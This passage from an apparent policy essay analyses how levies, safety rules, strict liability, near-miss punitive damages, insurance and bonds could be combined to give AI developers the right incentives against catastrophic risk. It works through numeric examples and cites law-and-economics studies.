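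To require the safeguard in the $10 trillion case, a regulator needs almost the same information as it would to set the levy. If it knows that the safeguard costs $1 billion and halves the risk, it should require the safeguard when the annual chance of catastrophe is at least about 0.02%, compared with 0.016% for the levy to succeed. Overestimating the risk also does less harm under a rule. A regulator that believed the risk was 1% would still be correct to require this safeguard, but the matching levy of $95 billion might close the developer down.

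The levy does better than requiring a safeguard when the regulator does not know what the safeguard costs. Suppose it is equally likely to cost $1 billion or $8 billion a year, and only the developer knows which. Requiring it gains society $4.01 billion if it costs $1 billion and loses $2.99 billion if it costs $8 billion, for an average gain of $510 million. Under a correct levy, the developer buys the safeguard only if it costs $1 billion, and the average gain is about $2 billion.

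So a state that could set a levy could often set a useful rule as well, but relying on the rule alone would not always be wise. Weil accepts that rules are good at making companies adopt well-established safety practices. His objection is strongest where no such practices exist, and he believes none exist for making very capable AI systems safe.

### Using rules and liability together

A legislature can combine remedies. The legal scholar Brian Galle has argued for charging firms before any harm occurs, partly because some cannot pay afterwards. *In Praise of Some Ex Post Regulation* (2016), a reply to him, defends charging afterwards but accepts that a mixture of the two may be best in many situations.

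Shavell's 1983 model gives one reason to combine regulation with liability. A regulator that doesn't know how dangerous each firm is has to set one standard for all of them, so it requires the care that would be ideal for a firm of average danger. Safer firms then spend too much on care, and more dangerous ones too little. Under liability, each firm can choose its level of care using what it knows about its own risk, but it has enough reason to be careful only if it has enough money to pay for the harm it might cause.

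Suppose four developers use the same precautions as in the $100 billion case. Two are worth $16 billion each and two could pay for any accident. In each pair, one developer could cause $25 billion of harm and the other $175 billion, and the regulator cannot tell which is which. The table adds up what the developers spend on care and the expected harm that remains:

| Policy | Two poorer developers | Two richer developers | Total cost |
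|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $5.6 billion | $3.45 billion | $9.05 billion |
| A rule requiring $900 million of care | $3.8 billion | $3.8 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Liability and a rule requiring $770 million | $3.84 billion | $3.6 billion | $7.44 billion |

Under both policies, the poorer developers do only what the rule requires, while the rich developer with the more dangerous system spends about $1.2 billion because it would have to pay for an accident. Liability partly makes up for the lower standard, so the regulator can require less of the rich developer with the safer system.

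The example follows Schmitz (2000). *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* showed that differences in wealth among firms can justify using both liability and regulation. Schmitz found that if all firms were equally rich, and courts raised damages enough to make up for harm that never leads to a lawsuit, one policy alone would always do as well as both. He also noted that a regulator that could see each firm's wealth might apply the standard only to poor firms and leave rich ones to liability. That would cut the total cost in the example to $7.25 billion, but he thought treating firms unequally in this way might be legally unacceptable.

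Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, gave a different reason for using liability and regulation together. They considered a firm that could pay for harm but did not know how much care a court would require under negligence. In an earlier version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) showed that slight uncertainty leads the firm to take too much care, because a little extra spending makes it much less likely to lose in court. Great uncertainty can lead it to take too little. Their example of great uncertainty was genetic engineering, which was then new, and AI is now in a similar position.

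Suppose a developer in the $100 billion case expects a court to require $1.8 billion of care half the time and no more than $300 million otherwise. It will spend about $610 million, accepting that it may lose in court, although the ideal is $900 million. Now suppose a regulator requires at least $200 million, and courts never accept less than that. If this minimum rules out three-quarters of the lenient outcomes, the chance that a court requires $1.8 billion rises to 80%. The developer then spends about $790 million, even though it was already spending about three times the regulator's minimum.

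For this reason, Kolstad and colleagues conclude that a regulator should set its standard below the ideal level of care when the firm also faces negligence claims. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) treated this result as a conjecture and tried to complete the argument. Schmitz later objected that the model does not explain why anyone should use liability, since a regulator who knew the ideal level could require it. This objection is weaker for AI, where nobody knows the ideal level and a regulator may be able to identify only an obvious minimum.

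These arguments don't make liability useful against a harm that hardly anyone could pay for or sue over. Shavell found that when liability is weak enough, regulation alone does as well as both together. Preventing extinction would depend entirely on a rule or levy, although liability would still help to prevent smaller accidents.

### Charging only once for each risk

A developer subject to several remedies could pay more than once for the same danger. Without the safeguard, the large developer causes $10.02 billion of expected harm a year. If it faced ordinary liability, the full levy and full near-miss damages, it would expect to pay $19.52 billion. The safeguard would then be worth $9.76 billion to it, almost twice its value to society. To avoid this, the state should set the remedies so that the developer's total expected payments equal the expected harm.

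The levy leaves out the damages that victims could collect. A jury awarding near-miss damages could likewise subtract the levy from the risk it charges for. Suppose the tax authority put the chance of catastrophe at 0.05% and collected $4.75 billion a year, and a jury later found that the correct figure was 0.1%. The jury should charge only for the missing $4.75 billion a year, which makes the punitive award for a $1 billion incident $237.5 billion, rather than the $475 billion it would be without the levy. If the authority's estimate had been right, there would be no punitive award. The award would therefore correct the authority's underestimate, and a developer that had persuaded the authority to accept a low figure would risk paying for it later.

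Insurance needs a similar adjustment. If the large developer bought another $20 billion of cover, the amount it could not pay would fall by $20 billion and its levy by $20 million a year. A fair annual premium for that cover against the catastrophe would also be $20 million, so its total payments would stay the same. Weil told Filan that near-miss damages could work in a similar way. He thought the largest policies available were around $10 billion, and would let a developer raise that limit by showing that it could insure more. A developer with a $100 billion policy would owe punitive damages only for the risk of harm beyond $100 billion.

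If the developer also stood to lose a $20 billion bond after failing an audit, the authority would have to subtract the expected forfeiture from the levy. That would reduce the levy by $2 billion for a developer without the safeguard, which has a 10% chance of failing, and by $400 million for one with the safeguard, which has a 2% chance. The safeguard would then save the developer the correct total of $5.01 billion a year.

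The authority should subtract from the harm only what the developer itself would pay, because payments by competitors help victims but cost the developer at fault nothing. Suppose five developers pool their liability and could together pay victims $2.5 trillion. If the authority subtracted all of that, each developer's levy would fall to $7.5 billion, and the safeguard would save the developer $4.01 billion instead of $5.01 billion. The authority could use part of the levy to compensate the competitors for the risk they carry.

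A legislature may also want to give credit for obeying safety rules. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that mistakes by courts make lawsuits unpredictable and discourage firms from activities that benefit society. In their model, obeying a safety standard should sometimes free a firm from liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty. If a legislature fully exempted the large developer from liability for using the safeguard, the developer's levy would have to rise from $4.75 billion to $5.01 billion a year to replace the lost damages. The developer would also lose its reason to take precautions that the tax authority could not see. Weil proposes that any new AI safety law state expressly that it does not displace tort claims, because a court might otherwise decide that it does.
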